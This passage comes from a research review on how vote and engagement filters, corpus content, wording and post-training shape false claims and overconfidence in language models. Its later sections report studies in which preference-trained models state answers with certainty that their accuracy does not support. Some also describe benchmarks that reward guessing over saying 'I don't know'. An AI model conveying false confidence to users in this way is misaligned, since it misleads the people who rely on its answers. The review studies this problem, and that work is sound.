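A controlled experiment did not find the same effects. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, had 91 people rate pieces of code on a simulated Stack Overflow page, varying each answer's position and score. Neither position nor score significantly affected how helpful people found the code, but explanatory comments inside the code did. With 91 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The task may also explain the difference, since participants had to rate the code they were shown, while visitors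 to the real site can upvote the first answer that works and leave.

### An experiment with random upvotes

The best evidence that earlier votes change later ones comes from a randomised experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran from December 2010 to May 2011 on an unnamed social news site much like Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that they randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments one artificial upvote and 1,942 one artificial downvote. The remaining 95,290 were the control group.

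After an artificial upvote, the next vote was 32% more likely to be positive than in the control group. By the end of the five months, comments with an artificial upvote had scores 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect on scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users added their own downvotes while others upvoted to offset the artificial one, and the two reactions cancelled out over time.

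He and his co-authors also asked whether the artificial votes had only attracted different voters, such as people who upvote everything. They found little sign of this. Within groups of users they could follow over time, the proportion of upvotes changed, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

A chance first upvote can lift a weak comment above a score cutoff, while voters tend to reverse a chance first downvote. As a result, chance puts more comments above the cutoff than it keeps below it.

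The artificial upvotes went to true and false comments alike, so they didn't favour falsehood, but they added noise that made the score a weaker guide to accuracy. Herding would favour false comments if the first voters tended to believe them. That seems most likely on topics where a myth is popular, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that herding was strongest in politics, culture and society, and business.

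### Which writing style wins votes

Voters also respond to how a comment sounds. The most recent evidence comes from *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers. The paper is about search, not pretraining, but it also measures which features of a comment's language go with a high score, as a baseline for the tool's selections.

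Researchers gave a retrieval tool 10,000 questions based on posts in 20 advice and support communities, on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They then downloaded the threads it retrieved, which contained 14.68 million comments. They compared comments only with others in the same thread, so a thread's topic and popularity cannot explain the differences between comments.

Formal comments scored higher. Comments that sounded like personal experience scored lower, as measured by words such as "I", the past tense, and words for feeling and perceiving. Cheerful comments also scored lower, while toxic and negative ones scored very slightly higher. Goyal and colleagues did not check which comments were true. Their sample consists of threads picked by a search tool, and voters in a subreddit such as r/funny may well have different preferences.

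Suppose someone asks about a side effect of a drug. One person replies in textbook prose that the drug can't cause it, and another writes, "this happened to me for two weeks". The first reply has the style that tends to win votes, even if it is wrong. The classifier behind GPT-3's corpus also gave lower scores to text containing "I" and "you", so a developer who combined a vote cutoff with such a classifier would filter out personal accounts at both steps.

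### When a vote cutoff changes the share of false text

Whatever drives the votes, Mohri and colleagues' formula for filters applies to a vote cutoff too. Let *a* be the fraction of false posts that pass the cutoff, and *b* the fraction of true posts that do. If a share *f* of *N* posts is false, *Nfa* false ones and *N*(1 − *f*)*b* true ones remain, so the new share of false posts is

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

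The formula is easier to remember as odds. A cutoff multiplies the odds of false to true by *a*/*b* and affects the result only through that ratio.

The table starts from 40% false posts. The pass rates are illustrative.

| False posts that pass | True posts that pass | Share of false posts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 70% | 35% | 57% |
| 35% | 70% | 25% |

In the third row, 1,000 posts contain 400 false and 600 true ones, of which 280 and 210 pass.

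Studies of engagement seldom report *a* and *b*. They usually report average scores for true and false posts, which can be a poor guide to pass rates. A single false post with 10,000 votes greatly raises the average for false posts, but it counts as only one post toward the pass rate at a cutoff of 3.

### Stack Overflow and insecure code

Votes on Stack Overflow should be a relatively good guide to accuracy. Many of the site's users are professionals, and anyone can run the code in an answer to see if it works. Users also need 15 reputation points to vote an answer up and 125 to vote one down, and those with at least 20,000 can edit or delete other people's posts. Most reputation points come from other users' upvotes.

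Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether votes reflect a kind of error that running the code will not reveal. They searched the site for answers containing Java code that used security libraries. To get a sample they could label by hand, they kept only code that appeared at least twice on the site in similar form. They checked each piece against a list of known weaknesses, such as short encryption keys or the broken hash function MD5. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure.

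The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5, but the difference was not significant in a test that compares ranks (*p* = 0.97). If you picked one answer of each kind at random, neither was reliably more likely to have the higher score. A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap in the averages. If so, a low score cutoff would let through both kinds at about the same rate, and a very high one could select for insecure code.

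Askers had accepted 239 of the 644 insecure answers (a pass rate of *a* = 37.1%) and 297 of the 785 secure ones (*b* = 37.8%). A developer who kept only accepted answers would discard almost two thirds of the answers and lower the insecure share only from 45.1% to 44.6%.

A filter on the author's reputation would do somewhat better. Users with at least 20,000 points wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34%) were insecure. (An earlier passage of the same paper gives 26 of 72, or 36%.) Fischer and colleagues conclude that readers can't use reputation to decide which answer to trust, and they are right, because a third of these experts' answers were insecure. But a developer choosing text in bulk only needs a filter that lowers the insecure share. This one would lower it from 45% to 34%, though it would also discard 85% of the answers.

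The worst category was code for encrypted web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. Typically, a programmer gets an error because the program can't verify a server's certificate, and the answer shows how to make the program trust every certificate. This gets rid of the error but also removes the protection against impostors. Fischer and colleagues attribute the votes for such code mainly to its being simple and getting rid of the error. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers had 32 copies, 13 of them accepted. One copy included a warning against using the code in a real product, and about six others had a comment below them about the weakness. A corpus that stores comments separately from answers would lose the link between those comments and the code.

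Some answers were acceptable when people voted for them and kept those votes after the advice became outdated. Of 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, 6 used MD5 and 4 used an early version of the TLS encryption protocol, which researchers didn't show to be broken until 2011 and 2012. In one thread from 2011, the asker accepted an answer that used DES, an obsolete cipher. Commenters pointed out the problem, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013, but the team found few corrections of this kind. Older answers have also had longer to collect votes, so applying a vote cutoff to an old archive may favour outdated advice on any subject that changes.

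Insecure code was also copied more than secure code, with an average of 3.8 copies per group of similar code, compared with 3.0. The difference is small but statistically significant. A vote cutoff doesn't correct for it, because each copy has its own score. How often a claim appears in the corpus affects the pretraining prior, so insecure code pasted into many threads can have more influence on the model even where votes give it no advantage.

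*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, looks only at code that ended up in Android apps. It also concludes that the site's feedback system is not good enough to show which code is secure, and it casts doubt on whether warnings in the answers affect scores at all. People voting often can't see security mistakes. Votes may work better for more ordinary programming errors, since a user who runs the code and sees it crash has a reason to downvote it.

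### False news in open feeds

On a general social network, most voters are not experts and few can test a claim. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of accuracy and sharing, traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. Fact-checking organisations had already rated the stories as true, false or mixed. False stories reached more people, travelled faster and passed through longer chains of retweets than true ones. They were also about 70% more likely to be retweeted, after controls for differences between the accounts that posted them.

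In *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the same Twitter data, comparing false cascades with true ones of equal size. Most of the differences in depth and shape disappeared. Large cascades tend to have long chains whatever they are about, and false stories had more large cascades. False news therefore seems to spread the way true news does, except that each exposure is slightly more likely to lead to another retweet.

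The surviving finding, about cascade size, is the one that matters for choosing text by engagement, because a retweet cutoff depends on a cascade's size and not its shape. If false stories more often grow large, they pass the cutoff at a higher rate than true ones (*a* is greater than *b*), and the cutoff raises the share of false text. However, this result applies to stories that fact-checkers had picked out, which are contested almost by definition. A random sample of tweets would contain many dull statements, both true and false, and the pass rates could be quite different.

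Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement add another stage of selection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for a group of users with the latest tweets from the accounts those users followed. The ranking showed them more angry tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. What people click on can differ from what they say they want, so an engagement count can be a doubtful measure even of appeal. The study did not test accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about false claims.

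### News on Reddit

Reddit looks better than Twitter on this point, and it has supplied far more of the engagement-selected text in known corpora. *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing* (Weld, Glenski and Althoff, 2021) studied links to news sites in more than 100,000 Reddit communities. Links to extremely biased or unreliable sources received 20% fewer upvotes than links to more neutral or more factual ones. They also got 30% fewer exposures from crossposts, where a user shares a post in a second community. Weld and colleagues suggest that Reddit is more resilient to unreliable news than Twitter.

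With a 20% difference, how much a cutoff would help depends on where the developer sets it. As a rough model, suppose the chance that a post scores at least *k* is exp(−*k*/*m*), where *m* is the average score. Suppose also that true posts average 10 votes, false posts average 8, and 40% of posts are false.

| Cutoff | False posts that pass | True posts that pass | Posts kept | Share of false posts afterwards |
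|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 votes | 69% | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| 30 votes | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 24% |

A cutoff of 3 votes barely changes the share, while a cutoff of 30 improves it a good deal but removes 96% of the posts. Real vote counts have a longer tail than those in this model, with more posts that get enormous scores, which reduces the gain from a strict cutoff. Where false posts average more votes than accurate ones, a stricter cutoff makes the corpus worse.

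Comment counts show the same pattern as votes. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett sorted posts from 2016 to 2018 into true, mixed and false. According to The Jerusalem Post, they looked for political posts where a commenter had linked to a fact-check by PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post. The posts rated true drew more discussion, averaging 929 comments each. These threads were unusually busy, and someone had cared enough to look up a fact-check, so the finding may not apply to ordinary posts with only a few replies. Comment counts also don't distinguish agreement from argument.

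The reliability of links varied much more with the community where they were posted than with the number of votes they got. Weld and colleagues found that 99% of the extremely biased and unreliable content was in 0.5% of the communities. Excluding those communities would remove nearly all of it, whereas a cutoff of 3 votes would let most of it through if the model above is roughly right. But the 0.5% may include some very large communities, so excluding them could also remove a lot of ordinary discussion. The finding also covers only links to news sites. A comment that repeats a myth about cooking or medicine has no link to rate, and it can appear in any community.

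## How often do training corpora state false claims, and how confidently?

Researchers can find a myth that comes without a link only by searching the text for the claim itself. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this in *Diagnosing our datasets* for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama (an open reconstruction of the corpus behind Meta's first LLaMA models). They also asked language models about the same claims, so the answers can be compared with the text.

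### Counting a false claim in trillions of tokens

For the audit, Jia and colleagues turned each claim into a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and used a search tool to count the documents that contained both. Many of these documents contained both words by coincidence and had nothing to do with the claim. The researchers therefore looked for documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, about two or three lines of print, and kept at most 100 per claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown.

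The support ratio leaves out the unknowns:

support ratio = supporting / (supporting + opposing).

To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus support the claim, the team multiplied the number that contain both keywords by the fraction of those with the keywords close together, and then by the fraction of labelled documents that support the claim. The denominator of this last fraction includes the unknowns.

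Suppose 200,000 documents contain both words, and the words appear close together in 40% of those scanned. Of 100 labelled documents, 24 support the claim, 56 oppose it and 20 are unknown. The support ratio is 24/(24 + 56) = 30%, and the estimated number of supporting documents is 200,000 × 0.40 × 0.24 = 19,200.

The support ratio is a rough estimate of the pretraining prior on the false claim when nothing hints at the style of the document.

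### What the corpora contain

| Claim | Support ratio in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma | Support ratio in RedPajama | Support ratio in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% | 95% |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 | 56% | 75% |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% | 50% |
| Antiperspirants cause breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% | 54% |
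| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% | 44% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 35% | – |
| Masks lower oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 33% | 0% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 24% | 44% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 0% | 19% |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 4% | – |
| MMS treats autism | 6% | 120 | 5% | 58% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% | 4% |

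(Gerson therapy is a diet, chelation removes heavy metals from the blood, and MMS is a bleach that some sellers promote as a cure.)

The median support ratio for the 12 claims in Dolma is about 30%, and three of the claims have more documents for them than against them. But all 12 claims together have fewer than 100,000 supporting documents in a corpus of billions.

The claim with the most supporting documents doesn't have the highest ratio of supporting to opposing documents. Dolma has about 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, but the ratio implies that about 100,000 oppose it. Magnet therapy has only 330 supporting documents and about 170 opposing ones, probably because famous myths attract more fact-checks than claims about magnets and sore joints. Jia and colleagues similarly conclude that even an infrequent claim can reach a model's answers if too few documents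 debunk it.

The corpus also contains documents that dispute true claims. Of the Dolma documents that supported or disputed the claim that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% disputed it, because of personal anecdotes.

Each ratio comes from at most 100 documents. If 80 of them took a side, a ratio of 31% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable. C4 is the smallest and oldest of the three corpora, and some of its ratios are based on very few documents. The 58% for MMS, for example, corresponds to about 8 supporting documents. C4 also predates COVID, and most of its documents that mention masks and oxygen were about things like spa treatments.

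GPT-4o's labels are another source of error. Its judgments matched those of two human annotators 98% of the time on a different task, checking expanded medical acronyms, which is easier than deciding whether a long, rambling page supports a claim. GPT-4o also labeled a substantial fraction of the documents "unknown". Manual review found that these were mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and that many were near-duplicates.

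The search also misses documents that use other words, such as "jab" for "vaccine". The team chose the claims because they were disputed, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often a corpus is wrong about medicine in general.

### Which sites carry the claims

GPT-4o also sorted Dolma documents by type of site, using each document's web address and first 5,000 characters. The documents that supported the 12 claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. Patient forums are in neither list.

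So these myths seem to appear mainly in text by shops, bloggers and journalists rather than in people's answers to each other's questions. Dropping low-voted comments from the corpus would not remove any of the shop pages, blog posts or articles.

Patient forums mattered more for vocabulary. Jia and colleagues also looked for the sources of the shorthand clinicians use in hospital notes. For a typical abbreviation, patient forums supplied only 1 or 2% of the relevant documents, but they supplied 61% of those using "Abx" for antibiotics and 56% of those using "BM" for breast milk. Removing patient forums to get rid of medical myths would probably leave most of the 12 claims in place, and the model would see these two abbreviations used this way much less often.

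### What the models answered

Jia and colleagues asked four general models of 7 to 11 billion parameters (Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct) two questions about each claim. The first was whether there was any evidence for the claim. The second assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers sorted the answers by hand.

| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
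|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing | 54% | 13% | 31% |

If each model answered each question once, these percentages are out of 48 answers. Models with extra medical training did no better overall. They supported the claim in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed it.

The presupposing questions led to false answers even when the corpus barely supported the claim. All four models answered that there was no evidence for microchips in vaccines. But when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan-T5 produced technical-sounding explanations, although C4, Flan-T5's corpus, has a support ratio of 4% for this claim and about one supporting document. Alpaca's answer on chelation also suggested that it might help against cancer before mentioning the lack of evidence, although the sample from RedPajama, the closest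 open match to Alpaca's training text, contained no supporting documents.

The wording of the question can explain this. On the web, a page that asks how something works usually goes on to explain it, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to explain too, whatever the overall ratio for the claim. The direct question points the other way, since "Is there any evidence that..." sounds like the start of a fact-check. All four models had also been post-trained, which may have taught them to help a user who wants an explanation.

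To compare the answers with the corpora, the team scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral answer and 2 for support, then added up each claim's scores across both questions. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. Neither correlation is strong, and both are smaller in size than the roughly 0.59 needed for statistical significance with 12 claims.

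The team also split the claims into two halves by support ratio. Alpaca averaged 0.50 points per claim on the half with lower ratios and 1.50 on the other half. OLMo averaged 0.33 and 0.67. Each half has six claims, so OLMo's averages are totals of 2 and 4 points, and one or two different answers would have closed the gap. When the team split the claims by number of supporting documents instead, OLMo scored the same on both halves, and Alpaca scored higher on the half with fewer documents.

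The clearest cases are the claims about fluoride and magnet therapy, which have the two highest ratios in Dolma. None of the three models with open training corpora denied either claim. Only a few hundred documents supported the magnet therapy claim, so models can evidently fail to deny a false claim even when few documents support it.

The ratio is also the better predictor in theory, because a model that minimises its loss matches the proportions in its training data. The number of documents should matter more where they all agree, since accuracy then depends only on whether the model has seen the fact often enough to learn it. Medical acronyms are close to this case, and for them the estimated number of relevant documents had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 with accuracy. These findings are all correlational, so showing that the documents caused the answers requires experiments that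 insert false text into a corpus.

### Claims outside medicine

How much false text a corpus contains depends heavily on the subject. In Mohri and colleagues' search for material on exam questions, at most 8% of the documents that took a side took the wrong one. In Fischer and colleagues' sample of Stack Overflow answers, 45% were insecure. The rates for Jia and colleagues' medical claims range from 4% to 66%.

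Two of those 12 claims, that 5G causes COVID and that vaccines contain microchips, are conspiracy theories. Their support ratios of 13% and 4% are among the lowest in Dolma, so most documents that take a side on them refute them. Two examples can't represent all conspiracy theories, and both of these got heavy press coverage. A conspiracy theory that journalists never noticed might have a support ratio closer to that of magnet therapy.

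Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from the errors of 14 models, across nine kinds of task, and searched training corpora for the source of some of them. They sort errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, but the model got it wrong anyway.
- Type B: the training text contained the false fact, or the model took a fact out of context.
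- Type C: the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

The types of error varied by subject. When models wrote programs that used nonexistent software packages, the names of those packages were often in the corpus. The corpus also often contained the right college for a US senator when models named the wrong one.

An audit of false claims in a corpus can explain only Type B errors, and not all of those. For example, a programmer can truthfully post code that loads a package from their own computer, but a model makes an error if it recommends that package to someone else. Removing every false sentence from the corpus would not prevent such errors, or any of Types A and C.

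### Phrases of certainty and doubt

The medical audit records which side a document takes but not how sure its writer sounds. Writers show how sure they are with epistemic markers, such as "I'm certain", "maybe" or "Wikipedia says". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) reports how 50 of these phrases affect a model's answers. Each phrase was added after a trivia question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and the model continued the text.

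The main model tested was the base version of GPT-3. Across four sets of questions, it answered correctly 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% of the time after expressions of certainty. On one set, its accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

Much of the drop in accuracy came from phrases such as "we know" and "we realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, while many other phrases gave 100%. Accuracy was higher with phrases that mention a source than with those that don't. On one set, the model scored 66% with "Online says it's" and 63% with no phrase.

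There were exceptions. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, "It must be" led to the highest accuracy of the 50 phrases, though the model did better without any phrase. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 82% after hedges and 79% after phrases that stress certainty. The pattern may not hold for the models of 2026.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation of why sounding certain would make a model less accurate. They used the Stack Exchange part of The Pile, where they could count phrases separately in questions and answers.

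| Phrases, per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ("I think", "it might be" and three others) | 222 | 436 |
| Certainty ("I know", "I'm sure" and five others) | 280 | 104 |
| Certainty, without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

People asking questions use phrases of certainty more often than people answering them, who more often use phrases of doubt. A model that has learned this pattern might associate "I'm certain" with writers who are asking a question and so don't have the answer.

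The last row, which subtracts one phrase from the team's counts, weakens this interpretation considerably. The whole difference in certainty comes from "I know", which askers often use to describe what they have already tried or understood. "I'm sure" is only slightly more common in questions, and "it must be" is more common in answers. The uncertainty result is more robust, since the five phrases remain about twice as common in answers even without "I think".

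When the researchers read samples of the text, they found that people often use these phrases for purposes other than saying how sure they are. Someone who writes "I'm sure it's a simple error" is admitting that they can't find the error. "I think you meant to write..." is a polite correction from someone who is probably quite sure. In 100 passages containing "100%", only 3 writers expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This might be why accuracy usually peaked when the prompt included a stated certainty of 70 to 90% and fell when it was 100%.

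The team's account of the cause is plausible but untested. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 on The Pile, and the team did not retrain a model on text with the phrases changed.

### False claims without any marker

People may most often state false claims as plain sentences, such as "Fluoride causes cancer." Someone who believes this has no reason to add "maybe" or "I'm certain", which people tend to say when they expect disagreement.

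The Stack Exchange counts fit this. In answers, all 12 phrases together occur 540 times per million words, or about once every 90 sentences if a sentence has 20 words. The list leaves out common words such as "probably" and "perhaps", but even if the true rate is ten times higher, roughly eight sentences in nine have no marker.

These counts don't distinguish false sentences from true ones. False statements might contain more hedges than true ones if people who are wrong tend to half suspect it, or fewer if they don't. Finding out would require labelling the same documents for both truth and wording. Jia and colleagues labelled the side a document takes, and Zhou and colleagues counted phrases, so neither study shows how many false claims appear without a marker.

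Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and had them choose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after phrases like "I'm certain it's", and just as often after a plain "The answer is". After expressions of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that learns to state myths in plain sentences will therefore sound sure of them, even if its training text contains no expressions of certainty.

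### Does overconfidence come from pretraining or post-training?

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0.30 for one that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time.

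Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format in which people normally use them. Averaging their results over the six models gives these calibration errors:

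| How the model's confidence is measured | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to each answer option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Percentage it states when asked | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase it chooses, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the first row, nearly three quarters of the final error arises after pretraining. This makes sense, because pretraining penalises a model for probabilities that don't match the text. In the other two rows, about two thirds of the final error is already in the base model. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the answers people write, but that objective doesn't link a phrase like "90% sure" to the model's own accuracy.

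The base models' poor figures may overstate how much overconfidence they learned from human text. Developers don't train base models to follow requests, so some may have failed because the task was unfamiliar. The researchers asked about all four options of each question, only one of which is right. A model that replied "65%" every time would therefore have a calibration error of 0.40 without being overconfident about any particular answer.

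Another way to separate the stages is to trace a model's stated confidence back to its training documents. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) retrieved ten documents resembling each test question and its answer, and ten resembling the request for a confidence figure. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would push the model in a similar direction to training on the confidence statement.

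In OLMo2-13B, documents that merely contained language about confidence usually had more influence than documents on the subject of the question, in both pretraining and post-training text. The model may therefore have learned how people express confidence without learning when confidence is warranted. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, documents on the subject had more influence. Xia and colleagues note that such influence estimates are noisy. The results also differ too much between these two sibling models to generalise from either.

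Post-training also changes how models word their answers, and the evidence points to training on human preferences as the cause. Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after preference training. When asked to indicate how sure they were, the base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, as did a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained only on example answers. After preference training, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

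The team then examined an open reward model. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human judgments used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. So the judges disliked hedging but didn't reward expressions of certainty, and a model trained on their preferences will mostly answer in plain statements. When they weren't asked to show their confidence, the nine models in the study expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of answers.

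Researchers disagree about whether the earlier stage of post-training, which uses example answers, also makes models overconfident. *BaseCal* (2026) cites studies that found overconfidence after both stages. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which training on example answers tended to keep confidence calibrated and only reward-based methods inflated it. The studies may be measuring different things, since a model's probabilities can become too extreme while its wording stays modest.

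Benchmarks give developers another reason to train models that guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, says most benchmarks give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points if it guesses and gets none if it answers "I don't know".

More recent models still use phrases of confidence unreliably. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven post-trained models, including GPT-4o, were right when they used phrases such as "fairly certain". Each phrase had a fairly stable accuracy within one set of questions, but its accuracy shifted between sets, and so did the ranking of phrases by accuracy. The average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, so a phrase used with mostly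 correct answers on one subject could be used with much less reliable answers on another. More accurate models used the phrases more consistently.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reports that, for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. The result comes from only one narrow task, judging a writer's age.

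The better-calibrated signal from pretraining seems to remain inside the model after post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in a base model's internal activity that tracked confidence. Shifting the post-trained version's activity along the same direction raised or lowered its stated confidence in all three model families tested. Post-trained models may therefore still represent uncertainty about an answer without expressing it.

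## When documents disagree, which claim does a model learn?

A corpus usually contains text on both sides of a disputed claim, and the two sides usually differ in more than their number of documents. One side may be better written or come from better sources, and the wrong documents may all make the same mistake or each make a different one. Researchers have tested these factors one at a time, mostly with artificial text that let them hold the others fixed.

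### How often a fact appears

Older models recalled a fact reliably only if it appeared many times in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. In a hand-checked sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

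To test whether rare facts are simply harder, the team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

A newer result combines frequency with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niche ones with fewer than 50. They checked each reference against library databases and scored it from 0 (invented) to 1 (correct in every detail). For the 16 models in their main analysis, the average score followed an S-shaped curve,

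score = *σ*(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*),

where *σ* is the logistic function, *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of publications on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in scores. In a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many publications went with a rise of about 0.08, while a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher. A topic would therefore need roughly 600 times as many publications to make up for a model one tenth the size.

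The curve has no step in it, so there is probably no fixed number of appearances after which a model knows a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) likewise treats learning as a curve of accuracy against exposures, because there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned something. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone does not determine what they learn and forget during training. When a fact first appears may also matter.

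All of these studies count support for the right answer and ignore competing answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied real disagreements. They looked for contradictory pairs among web pages that the DCLM quality classifier had scored low, and kept a pair only if authoritative sources elsewhere backed both versions. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. They then asked 32 models 1,094 questions of this kind without showing them any sources.

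The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. To see whether frequency could explain the missing versions, Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version in a public corpus. When support for the more common version was one standard deviation higher, models were 10 percentage points less likely to fail completely but 14 points more likely to give just one version. When the less common version had more support, they were 15 points more likely to give both. Extra documents supporting the more common version therefore seem to help a model learn about the subject, but it seems to need documents supporting the less common version to learn that one too. However, the counts don't come from the models' training data, and the score for a partial answer doesn't show which version the model gave.

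A model's probabilities can also reflect a disagreement that its answers don't show. If the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.60 and the software always outputs the most probable answer, users will see the false one every time.

### Style and spelling

When formal and casual documents disagree, a model tends to learn the formal document's claim. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, they used templates written with GPT-4's help to turn one set into five short biographies in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and the other set into five in another style, such as that of social media.

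The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to two short, plain sentences, each stating one version of a fact. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the version from style A, so 50% means no preference.

| Style A | Style B | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
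| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

Both versions appeared equally often, so frequency can't explain the difference. The newspaper version still beat the novel version in 64.8% of pairs when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so similarity between the test sentences and the newspaper text can't explain it either. In a separate test without contradictions, the model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific text than from the casual styles.

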